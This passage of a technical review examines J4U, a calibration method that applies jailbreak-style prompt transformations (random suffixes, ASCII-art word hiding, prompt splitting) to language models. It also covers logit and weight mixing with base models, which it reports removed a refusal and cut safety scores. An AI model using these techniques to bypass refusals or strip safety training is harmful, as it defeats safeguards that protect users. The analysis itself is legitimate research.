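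The theory can still hold when the reference model is reset during training. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, i rounds at strength β produce the same model as one round at β/i from the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also gives this relation. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 26 rounds would be equivalent to one round with β at about 0.00004. The closed form could then still describe a path back to the base model, but moving back to the most recent reference would undo only the last 400 steps.

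The full DeepSeek-R1 is harder to fit into the theory because no single reward and β describe its training. Its developers fine-tuned the base model on example conversations, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again, and then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning with extra rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training long reasoning, drops the penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point anyway, so models trained this way have no β to raise.

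Two of the four models that Biéchy and colleagues tested were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate larger models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the family that includes their DeepSeek-R1-32B learned from R1's outputs instead of going through reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) confirms that two smaller members of the family had no reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the lightweight Qwen3 models also learned from larger models instead of going through the full four-stage training.

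A distilled model can inherit narrow answers from its teacher. But the teacher's reinforcement learning started from a different reference model than the distilled model's base, so the closed form applies to the distilled model only indirectly. Biéchy and colleagues saw most of their improvements on DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-4B, which is hard to explain by reinforcement learning. They suggest that the other two models may be more robust to jailbreaks.

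### Moving back with open weights

Someone with access to both the reference model and the aligned model can move between them without any special prompt. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that the closed form makes retraining unnecessary. If π_β is the aligned model, then for any λ above zero

π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_β(y)^λ

At λ = 1 this is the aligned model, and it approaches the reference model as λ approaches 0. The models in between are relaxations. In the first example, where β = 0.25, setting λ = 0.5 gives the same model as β = 0.5 and lowers A's probability from 0.98 to 0.88.

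Calculating this for every possible response is impractical, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time. At each step they run both models, add λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, and sample from the result. This only approximates the formula for whole responses, and it doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

The approximation worked well in Liu and colleagues' tests. When they trained a small model to write summaries of a given length, mixing produced rewards and lengths similar to those of models retrained with different penalties. Mixed and retrained models also generally gave similar results on summaries of Reddit posts, where another language model judged 1,000 outputs. They didn't measure calibration, and a model close to the reference was more likely to invent content when asked to rewrite a list of arguments without adding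 anything. In a separate demonstration, reducing λ to zero removed a refusal. This single example fits the idea that one change can weaken both refusals and other effects of alignment.

Mixing could also test relaxation directly, which black-box access does not allow. A researcher could apply a jailbreak-style transformation to harmless questions, record how often the model gives each answer, and check whether a single value of λ reproduces those frequencies across all the questions. Biéchy and colleagues report no such comparison, although three of their four models have open weights.

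Later work has looked for ways to combine the two models more selectively or with less compute. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses both models during generation to get varied text without losing quality. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merges their weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than either original. Its results are the most direct evidence that partly undoing alignment improves calibration. The table shows results for Google's Gemma-3-12B at different values of λ, where 0 is now the base model and 1 is the aligned model. Accuracy and ECE come from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark. A higher score on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, means safer output.

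| λ | Accuracy | ECE | Instruction-following | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The model merged halfway between the two has half the aligned model's ECE, and its accuracy is more than four points higher. Its top answer must have changed on at least 4% of the questions, so calibration improved even though the theorem's condition that the answers stay the same didn't hold. Lowering every confidence would not have raised accuracy, but it could still account for much of the fall in ECE. Hu and colleagues don't report whether merging makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

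Merging a model with its base model removes safety training faster than it restores calibration. Moving a tenth of the way back to the base model lowers instruction-following by less than one point but ToxiGen safety by 28 points, while ECE falls only from 0.533 to 0.430. Qwen2.5-7B loses about 25 points of safety at the same setting.

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) replace only one continuous block of the aligned model's layers with the corresponding layers of the pre-trained model. To choose the block, they ask for random digits or letters within a given range and look for the widest spread of valid answers, while keeping at least 90% of the aligned model's probability of giving a valid answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they choose layers 12 to 17, counting from zero. The search takes an hour or less on one graphics processor, and the resulting model needs no extra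 computation to run.

Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring the chosen layers increased the diversity of poems, stories and jokes by 42.5% on average and lowered their quality by 2.1%. Averaging all the weights increased diversity by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the model instead changed little, and restoring that many at the end could make answers much less accurate.

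Zhang and colleagues didn't measure calibration. A useful confidence estimate needs answers to vary mainly on questions that the model is likely to get wrong, but their factual questions had many valid answers, such as naming an American national park, and the restored models gave a wider range of correct ones. Their maths test is more relevant because it used problems that the aligned model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. The restored models solved more of these, whether they had one attempt or 64. But selecting problems that one model fails gives almost any other model an advantage. The test also left out the problems that the aligned model had solved, so it can't show whether the restored models' answers would have varied more on those too.

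## The J4U method and its measured results

J4U adds one step to repeated sampling. For each question, the user does the following:

1. Draw a new random version of a jailbreak-style transformation.
2. Apply it to the question, leaving any answer options as they are.
3. Send the result to the model and record one answer.
4. Repeat until there are K answers. Biéchy and colleagues use K = 10.
5. Take the most common answer, ŷ, as the model's answer and its share as the confidence.

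All ten answers come from transformed prompts, so ŷ can differ from the model's answer to the plain question. The ten requests don't depend on each other, so a user can send them all at once.

### The three transformations

Biéchy and colleagues adapted three transformations from jailbreak research. An example quiz question is "Which country has the longest coastline?", with Norway, Canada, Indonesia and Russia as the options.

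| Version | What the model receives in place of the question |
|---|---|
| Plain | Which country has the longest coastline? |
| Suffix | Which country has the longest coastline? x7}qL#2v |
| ASCII art | A drawing of the word "longest" made from keyboard characters, followed by: Which country has the ____ coastline? |
| Splitting | a = "longest coast", b = "Which country has the ", c = "line?", z = b + a + c |

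The suffix is a string of random characters. It simplifies an attack that uses a model's weights to search for a string that works. J4U can't run that search because it has only black-box access.

In the ASCII art version, a drawing replaces one randomly chosen word. A capital L, for instance, is a column of symbols with a row along the bottom. The model has to work out the word from the drawing and the rest of the sentence. In the splitting version, the model gets the text in labelled pieces, with an equation for putting them back in order.

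The ASCII art and splitting transformations also change the instructions, which now explain the format, tell the model to focus on the meaning of the text, and give a worked example with its own drawing or equation. Any effect of these two transformations could therefore come partly from the longer instructions.

### The two published baselines

Biéchy and colleagues compared J4U with plain repeated sampling and with two published black-box methods, verbalised confidence and rephrasing. Both published methods also use ten answers per question.

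For verbalised confidence, the user follows each answer with a second message, which asks the model how likely that answer is to be correct on a scale from 0 to 1. Biéchy and colleagues combined the ten scores with a formula from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*:

c = (sum of the scores given to ŷ) / (sum of all ten scores)

If seven answers are A with a score of 0.9 and three are B with a score of 0.6, the confidence in A is 6.3/8.1 ≈ 0.78, compared with 0.7 under repeated sampling. But if all ten answers are A, the confidence is 1.0 whatever the scores are. Ten scores of 0.5, for example, give 5/5 = 1.0. So the formula can't lower the confidence on questions where alignment has made all the answers agree, which are the ones J4U is meant to help with. The experiment is weak evidence against other ways of using the stated scores, such as averaging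 them.

Biéchy and colleagues asked the model for its scores in the same conversation, whereas Xiong and colleagues described using a separate chat session, on the assumption that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user, so the same-conversation scores were probably too high. This may not have mattered much, because the formula cancels out any increase that multiplies all ten scores by the same factor.

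The rephrasing baseline comes from *Just rephrase it!* by Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024). The model rewrites the question and answers the new version, and the user repeats this ten times. Yang, Chen and Pitas reported large improvements in calibration on three small models. With Mistral-7B, for example, replacing words with synonyms lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.258 to 0.12 on a set of school science questions, while accuracy fell from 74.2% to 61.9%. However, their main comparison was with a single answer given 100% confidence, and sampling more than once is enough to beat that. Biéchy and colleagues used a harder comparison, testing whether rephrasing improves on ten answers to the unchanged question.

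The paper's rephrasing baseline was at a disadvantage on SynthPAI, one of the three datasets. Word choice and style are part of the evidence in this gender-guessing task, but the baseline's prompt has the model reword the post itself. Splitting and the random suffix keep every word of the post, and ASCII art hides only one word. With rephrasing, accuracy fell by about four percentage points for three of the four models and stayed the same for the fourth.

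### Cost

Verbalised confidence and rephrasing each need two requests per answer, and the second has to wait for the first. J4U needs one. Biéchy and colleagues measured the extra cost of each method relative to repeated sampling:

| | Total tokens | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | about 0% | −7% |
| Splitting | +11% | −8% |
| ASCII art | +27% | +5% |
| Rephrasing | +63% | +26% |
| Verbalised confidence | +135% | +66% |

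The researchers have no explanation for why two of the transformations ran faster than the plain question. The reported token increase for splitting also looks slightly low. Splitting used 10% more input tokens and 17% more output tokens, and output makes up most of the total in the other rows, so the overall increase is probably nearer 16%. Either way, splitting uses far fewer tokens than the two baselines.

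The larger expense is sampling ten answers per question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists a price of $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, the closed model in the experiment. The experiment capped each response at 4,096 tokens, so the output for ten answers would cost at most about five cents.

### How the experiment worked

Biéchy and colleagues tested four reasoning models. Three have open weights: Qwen3-4B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which they ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. The fourth was GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models that OpenAI launched in July 2026. OpenAI describes Luna as roughly equivalent to the "nano" models in its earlier GPT-5 families. But in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Luna scores close to the flagship model, Sol, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (92.3% against 94.6%).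 None of the four was a flagship model, so the results don't show how J4U would work on one.

SynthPAI was the easiest of the three datasets to guess on because it had only two possible answers. SuperGPQA contains multiple-choice questions from 285 graduate disciplines, usually with about ten options each. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard expert questions, and the main results use only its multiple-choice part. The J4U experiment used the original exam rather than the refined set of 1,000 questions that replaced it in October in the main index of AI models published by Artificial Analysis (2026). For any dataset with more than 1,000 items, Biéchy and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000.

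They set the temperature to 0.7 for the open models, which makes answers somewhat more repetitive than sampling from the models' own probabilities would. Luna's interface doesn't offer the setting, so they chose medium reasoning effort instead. They raised the temperature to 1.5 when the open models rephrased the questions, but couldn't do this for Luna, which may have made Luna's rewrites more alike.

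Biéchy and colleagues excluded a prediction from the scores if the model ran past 4,096 tokens or gave its answer in the wrong format. They say that the share excluded was similar for all the methods, so this shouldn't favour J4U. But reasoning models tend to write more on hard problems, and that limit is short for Humanity's Last Exam, so the scores probably underrepresent the questions that need the longest reasoning.

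A two-sided bootstrap test at the 5% level compared each method with repeated sampling for every combination of model, dataset and metric. A bootstrap test redraws the data many times, with repeats allowed, to estimate how much a difference could vary by chance. Four models, three datasets and three calibration metrics give 36 comparisons per method. A method that performed no differently from repeated sampling would produce about two significant results on average, one in each direction. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all three metrics use the same answers.

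### Average results

These are the average changes from repeated sampling over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Negative numbers are improvements.

| | ECE, relative | ECE, absolute | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | −15.8% | −0.068 | −4.4% | −14.4% |
| ASCII art | −13.8% | −0.066 | −4.8% | −14.5% |
| Suffix | −2.9% | −0.008 | −1.7% | −6.4% |
| Rephrasing | −3.1% | −0.018 | +2.0% | −2.0% |
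| Verbalised confidence | +8.6% | +0.035 | +3.5% | +5.0% |

ASCII art improved on repeated sampling most reliably, with significantly better results in 18 of the 36 comparisons, including 7 of the 12 for ECE. Splitting was significantly better in 12, including 6 for ECE. Rephrasing was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three, which is not much more than chance would produce. Verbalised confidence was never significantly better.

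Biéchy and colleagues report that J4U's average ECE reduction is up to five times larger than that of existing methods, which is the ratio of 15.8% to 3.1%. The absolute reductions are 0.068 and 0.018, a ratio of just under four. The two ratios differ because rephrasing gained most on Humanity's Last Exam, where ECE starts at 0.57 to 0.80, so a given absolute change is a smaller percentage. Without SynthPAI, where rephrasing is at a handicap, the average reductions are about 0.076 for splitting and 0.031 for rephrasing, a ratio of about two and a half.

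That lower ratio makes rephrasing look slightly better than it was, because one of its gains is not a real improvement. On SuperGPQA with DeepSeek-R1-32B, rephrasing lowered ECE from 0.33 to 0.28, but accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) both became significantly worse. ECE improved because average confidence fell further than accuracy, from about 0.83 to 0.57. Biéchy and colleagues suspect that the rewritten questions had lost some of their meaning.

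The size of the deterioration under verbalised confidence is also doubtful. Biéchy and colleagues write that verbalised confidence, like the other methods, produces only multiples of 0.1, but the formula can produce values in between, such as the 0.78 above. If these values had their own bins, many bins would have held only one or two questions, which inflates ECE even for a calibrated method. For example, a question alone in its bin with a confidence of 0.78 has a gap of 0.22 if the answer is right and 0.78 if it is wrong. The results for Luna on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. ECE rose from 0.57 to 0.69, while the Brier score, which uses no bins, rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Verbalised confidence didn't significantly improve the Brier score or NLL either, so the conclusion that this form of it adds nothing to repeated sampling doesn't depend on the bins.

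The Brier scores are not comparable between datasets. On SuperGPQA they are all between 0.06 and 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.39 on SynthPAI, even though ECE is similar on the two datasets. This is probably because Biéchy and colleagues average the squared error over all the options, and most of the ten or so options on a SuperGPQA question have a probability near zero whatever the method. As a result, even a real improvement on SuperGPQA may be too small to show up in two decimal places.

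Relative changes are even less reliable for accuracy. ASCII art raised accuracy by an average of 7.0% in relative terms but lowered it by an average of 0.008 in absolute terms. The discrepancy comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy doubled from 7% to 14%. That result alone adds about eight percentage points to the average relative change over 12 combinations. It was also the only significant change in accuracy from any of the three transformations in the main results, although splitting and ASCII art gave slightly lower accuracy than repeated sampling for every model on SuperGPQA.

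### Differences between models

Averaging each model's ECE over the three datasets gives these results:

| | Repeated sampling | Splitting | ASCII art | Suffix | Rephrasing | Verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
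| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Splitting worked best on Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.23 on SynthPAI, from 0.39 to 0.25 on SuperGPQA and from 0.73 to 0.59 on Humanity's Last Exam. No other model improved this much on all three datasets.

For DeepSeek-R1-32B and gpt-oss-20b, most of the benefit from ASCII art came from Humanity's Last Exam. On that dataset, DeepSeek-R1-32B's ECE fell from 0.80 to 0.57, the largest single improvement in the main results. About 0.16 of that drop came from lower confidence and 0.07 from higher accuracy. On SuperGPQA, ASCII art raised the same model's ECE from 0.33 to 0.34. For gpt-oss-20b, ECE fell from 0.72 to 0.58 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 0.02 and 0.03 on the other two datasets.

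GPT-5.6 Luna is the only model tested that users can reach solely through a company's interface, so its results matter most for the method's intended use. Splitting and ASCII art both lowered its ECE and NLL on every dataset, but mostly by small amounts. Only two of these improvements were significant, both with ASCII art on SynthPAI, where ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.26 and NLL from 9.86 to 7.45. The suffix also significantly lowered NLL on SynthPAI, but it raised ECE on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.57 to 0.61. Resistance to jailbreaks may explain Luna's small gains, though Biéchy and colleagues didn't test this. Luna also had less room to improve, because its ECE started lowest.

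Biéchy and colleagues attribute the suffix's weaker results to its simplified design, and infer that stronger jailbreaks improve calibration more. Three transformations are too few to support that conclusion, especially when they differ in many other ways. For example, ASCII art and splitting make the model reconstruct the question before answering it, while a model can ignore a random suffix. The suffix still lowered ECE for all four models on SynthPAI, by 0.03 on average, but its average effect on the other two datasets was almost zero. A small disturbance may be enough to change an answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

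### Open-ended questions

Biéchy and colleagues also ran the experiment on questions from Humanity's Last Exam that have a short exact answer and no list of options. Three of the models got 2% or 3% of these right under repeated sampling, and Luna got 16%.

| ECE | Repeated sampling | Splitting | ASCII art | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
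| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

ASCII art was clearly the best method on the three open models, with a significant improvement on each. It gave no improvement on Luna. Splitting was almost no better than rephrasing, with average reductions of about 0.055 and 0.048. Only one of the three jailbreak-style transformations therefore gave a large improvement on open-ended questions, which makes the case for them as a group weaker than the main results suggest.

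The NLL figures for this test, around 8 for the three open models, are hard to interpret. A model that gets 2% of questions right should rarely include the correct answer among its ten samples. Each question where the correct answer is missing from the samples adds 34.5 to the total, so the average should be above 30 if NLL was calculated as in the main experiment. Biéchy and colleagues may have scored the confidence in the chosen answer instead of the probability of the correct one.

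### How much overconfidence remains

Repeated sampling has an average ECE of 0.44 over the 12 main combinations. Splitting and ASCII art both lower it to about 0.38, which leaves roughly 85% of the calibration error.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-4B and Luna remain very overconfident even with altered prompts. Because the models are overconfident almost everywhere, adding ECE to accuracy gives their approximate average confidence. Under repeated sampling, Qwen3-4B has an average confidence of about 0.85 and answers 12% of the questions correctly. With splitting, its best method on this benchmark, its confidence falls to about 0.70 and its accuracy is 11%. A user who trusted that confidence would expect seven correct answers out of ten and get about one. With ASCII art, Luna has an average confidence of about 0.78 and an accuracy of 23%.

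Some of this error arises because the top answer's share of ten samples is biased upward as a measure of confidence. If a model guesses at random among five options, its confidence should be 0.20, but the most common answer's share averages about 0.38, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. With splitting or ASCII art, the ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is between 0.55 and 0.67, so most of it comes from answers that still agree too often.

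### What NLL measures here

NLL improved by about 14% with both splitting and ASCII art. Each question for which the correct answer never appeared gets a penalty of 34.5, so dividing the average NLL by 34.5 gives a rough upper limit on the share of such questions.

With splitting, the share of questions on which none of the ten samples is correct falls from about 24% to 11% for Qwen3-4B on SynthPAI. SynthPAI questions have only two possible answers, so all ten samples gave the same wrong answer on these questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share falls from about 68% to 50%. Across all 12 combinations, splitting and ASCII art lower NLL by an average of 1.73 and 1.80 respectively, which corresponds to about five more questions per hundred with at least one correct sample.

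But a method that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 has an NLL only 1.8 higher on that question than one that gives it 0.6. That difference is about a twentieth of the penalty for missing the answer altogether.

### Why five samples are nearly enough

With a single sample, every method gives a confidence of 1.0, and ECE equals the error rate. Further samples lower the confidence on questions where the model's answers vary, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The average share of the more common answer is 1.0 with one sample, 0.79 with two, 0.75 with five and 0.71 with ten. The first five samples produce about 85% of the drop from 1.0 to 0.70, and the next five produce about another 11%.

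This fits the results from Biéchy and colleagues, in which ECE and the Brier score levelled off after about five samples and accuracy hardly changed as they added more. Yang, Chen and Pitas also found the lowest Brier score at around five samples when they rephrased questions. With more samples, ECE kept improving but accuracy slipped a little.

NLL falls more slowly because each new sample is another chance to find a rare correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, that answer appears at least once in 23% of batches of five and 40% of batches of ten. Biéchy and colleagues couldn't tell whether NLL had levelled off by ten samples. A user who only wants a confidence estimate could probably use five samples and halve the computation, but ten are more likely to include an answer that the model rarely gives.

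### Independent evidence

No independent group appears to have replicated J4U. Biéchy and colleagues plan to release their code once a journal or conference accepts the paper, and others should then be able to reproduce the results for the three open models. The results for Luna may change whenever OpenAI updates the model.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an independent audit of repeated sampling, found evidence of the problem that J4U tries to solve. On GPQA, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time but was right on only 48% of the questions, with an ECE of 0.41. A smaller version of the model was equally accurate, but its answers agreed less often and it was better calibrated.

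## Whether the added variation reflects real uncertainty

Suppose a model is asked ten times which country has the longest coastline. It answers "Canada" every time, but only seven times when a drawing replaces one word of the question. Biéchy and colleagues would say that the model was uncertain all along and that alignment training had hidden this. But the model also has to interpret the drawing, and it may have misread the word in the other three runs. The lower confidence would then come from the harder prompt, and would be weak evidence of uncertainty about the answer to the plain question.

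Revealing a model's hidden doubt and making the question harder both lower confidence, so both would lower the expected calibration error (ECE) of an overconfident model. Revealed doubt should lower confidence mostly on questions the model gets wrong, while misread drawings could lower it on any question. Extra difficulty may still be useful, since a model that barely knows an answer may be more likely to get it wrong when the prompt gives it other work to do. Users need confidence to fall further on wrong answers than on right ones, whatever the cause.

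### More varied answers and reasoning

If J4U prompts make a model behave as if it had been trained with a stronger penalty, its answers should be more evenly spread and its reasoning more varied. Biéchy and colleagues tested both predictions. They used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread. To measure how varied the reasoning was, they turned each written chain into an embedding and calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They couldn't measure this for GPT-5.6 Luna because its reasoning is not visible to users.

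| Average change from repeated sampling | Answer entropy | Similarity of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | +64.6% | −14.6% |
| ASCII art | +47.7% | −28.0% |
| Suffix | +11.8% | −3.5% |
| Rephrasing | about +40% | about +1% |

The rephrasing row was calculated from the paper's results for each model and dataset. Splitting raised entropy significantly in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, ASCII art in 11, and the suffix in 6.

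Both predictions held on average, but the entropy result adds little to the calibration results. SynthPAI questions have only two possible answers, so the entropy of the samples depends only on the share of the top answer and rises whenever confidence falls. With more options, confidence and entropy don't always move together, but they still mostly measure the same change.

The rephrasing results also show that higher entropy doesn't guarantee better calibration. Rephrasing raised entropy almost as much as ASCII art did, but it barely improved ECE and made the average Brier score slightly worse. More than half of the entropy increase came from DeepSeek-R1-32B. That model's entropy on SuperGPQA rose from 0.32 to 0.84, the largest relative increase in the experiment. Its accuracy fell sharply in the same run, so the answers may have varied because rephrasing damaged the questions.

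The reasoning test has a different problem. Each of the ten ASCII art prompts usually hides a different word, so the embeddings of the reasoning would differ even if the model thought about the actual question in the same way every time. The results for individual datasets suggest that this matters. With ASCII art on SynthPAI, the similarity of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning fell from 0.85 to 0.45, but the entropy of its answers rose only from 0.30 to 0.35. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning became very slightly more alike (from 0.47 to 0.49), even though this combination had the largest ECE improvement in the main results. Biéchy and colleagues point out that its reasoning was already varied there, which left little room for more. Even so, the better calibration can't have come from more varied reasoning, at least as this test measures it.

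A stricter test would split the entropy of the answers in two:

H(answer) = average over versions of H(answer | version) + I(answer; version)

The first term is how much the answers vary when the model gets the same version of the transformed question repeatedly. The second, the mutual information, is how much the answer depends on which version the model gets. A relaxation operator makes the model behave like one particular, more lightly trained model. If every version has this effect, they all produce the same distribution of answers and the second term is zero. If the drawings disrupt different runs in different ways, the second term could be large. J4U takes only one answer from each version, so its data can't separate the two terms.

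### The check on easy questions

Biéchy and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts might add "generic variability" unrelated to what the model knows. To test this, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems on which all four models are about 95% accurate and well calibrated. High confidence is justified on these problems, so indiscriminate variation should make the uncertainty estimates noticeably worse. For comparison, they replaced 10% or 20% of the words in each problem with random dictionary words.

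| ECE on GSM8K | Repeated sampling | The three J4U transformations | 10% random words | 20% random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.04 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.03 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.04 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

None of the J4U changes in ECE or accuracy was significant, which is the best evidence in the paper that the transformations don't just scramble the model's answers. J4U can also separate an easy dataset from a hard one. With splitting, Qwen3-4B's average confidence stayed at 0.90 or above on GSM8K but fell from about 0.85 to 0.70 on Humanity's Last Exam. This is informative but coarse, since most users can tell grade-school arithmetic from expert questions without help.

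Replacing random words hurt calibration largely by causing underconfidence, which is a reason for caution. With 10% of the words replaced, the models' majority answers were still right on 93% to 95% of the problems. If a model is right 94% of the time, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.06 to its ECE, so at least two thirds of Qwen3-4B's 0.18 must come from underconfidence. Its ten samples agreed with each other less often than the accuracy of its majority answers warranted.

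On a hard dataset, the same loss of agreement would look like an improvement. Qwen3-4B correctly answers 12% of the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If random words lowered its confidence there by 0.15 without changing its accuracy, its ECE would fall from 0.73 to 0.58, about the same as the 0.59 with splitting. We don't know whether this would happen, because Biéchy and colleagues tried random words only on GSM8K, the one dataset in the paper where lower confidence is penalised.

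The comparison is also somewhat uneven. In a 50-word problem, replacing 10% of the words removes five of them, and one could be the word that indicates whether to add or subtract. ASCII art hides only one word and still shows the model what it was, and splitting hides nothing. Replacing a single word at random would be a closer match. GSM8K also isn't a demanding test of the difficulty explanation, because a model that finds the sums easy can probably decode a drawing first and still get them right. The extra work would only cause wrong answers on questions near the limit of the model's ability.

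### Lost accuracy on SuperGPQA

SuperGPQA is the best benchmark for checking whether the prompt changes reduce accuracy. The models score well above chance on its graduate-level questions, so their accuracy has room to fall.

| Accuracy on SuperGPQA | Repeated sampling | Splitting | ASCII art | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 41% | 40% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47% | 43% | 44% | 46% |
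| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 50% | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 65% | 64% | 68% |

Both stronger transformations lowered accuracy for all four models, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Biéchy and colleagues found no individual drop significant and concluded that J4U does not significantly reduce accuracy. Taken together, though, the drops are hard to attribute to chance. They average a little over four points for splitting and nearly five for ASCII art. If the margins printed beside the scores are 95% intervals and the models' errors are independent, each average is roughly three to four times its standard error.

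The other two datasets don't show the same pattern, but they were unlikely to. Accuracy at guessing the author's gender on SynthPAI is already close to chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, the three open models score between 7% and 13%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so a change that only made their answers more random could raise their accuracy. ASCII art doubled DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on that dataset, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence against the difficulty explanation than it would otherwise be.

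Accuracy can fall because the questions became harder, or because relaxation went far enough to change the model's top answer on questions where training had helped. But research on jailbreaks gives some reason to think that the form of the prompt is the cause.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used either instructions or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers, and compared the accuracy of these answers with that of the original model. On maths, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92% of the original accuracy. Filling the prompt with examples of answered questions reduced accuracy little, and having another model rework the prompt reduced it the most. Since some jailbreaks got past the refusals with almost no loss of accuracy, getting past them doesn't in itself make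 a model worse at maths.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports a test closer to J4U, in which GPT-4o answered 171 harmless exam questions from MMLU under 37 jailbreak transformations. The transformations that best prevented refusals elsewhere tended to lower its accuracy. If J4U works better with stronger jailbreaks, as Biéchy and colleagues suspect, those jailbreaks may also reduce accuracy more.

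More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken, though Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from size in models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. These are conservative estimates of the loss, because the researchers tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best.

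In that study, optimised suffixes barely reduced accuracy on any model, which matches the suffix column in the table above. Accuracy fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall, with an average loss of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the benchmark that depended least on reasoning. In a sample of responses that Zhu and colleagues checked, accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model had decoded the question correctly. A model that misreads a J4U drawing would presumably also do worse, but Biéchy and colleagues don't report how often models misread the drawings.

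If J4U works by making questions harder, it should improve calibration less for more capable models, which decode the prompts more reliably. GPT-5.6 Luna was the most accurate of the four models on SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and it had the smallest improvements in ECE. This is consistent with the difficulty explanation, but it is equally consistent with the suggestion that Luna resists jailbreaks.

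### Telling right answers from wrong ones

AUROC would show directly whether J4U assigns higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Biéchy and colleagues don't report it, though they could calculate it from the answers they collected. Some other recent work on confidence, such as *CALIBER* (2026), reports it alongside ECE and the Brier score.

The Brier score contains some of the missing information. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts. Group the answers by confidence, and let cₖ be the confidence in group k, aₖ the accuracy in that group, nₖ the number of answers in it, and a the overall accuracy:

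Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part, confusingly called *reliability*, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. It is closely related to ECE. The second part, *resolution*, is how much accuracy differs between groups. It is high when high-confidence answers are right much more often than the rest, and zero when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The last part, *uncertainty*, depends only on overall accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that the split is exact only if confidence barely varies within a group. With ten samples, each possible confidence value can have its own group, so this isn't a problem.

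Here are the three hypothetical models from the background section again, each with 70 right answers out of 100:

| Confidence given | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
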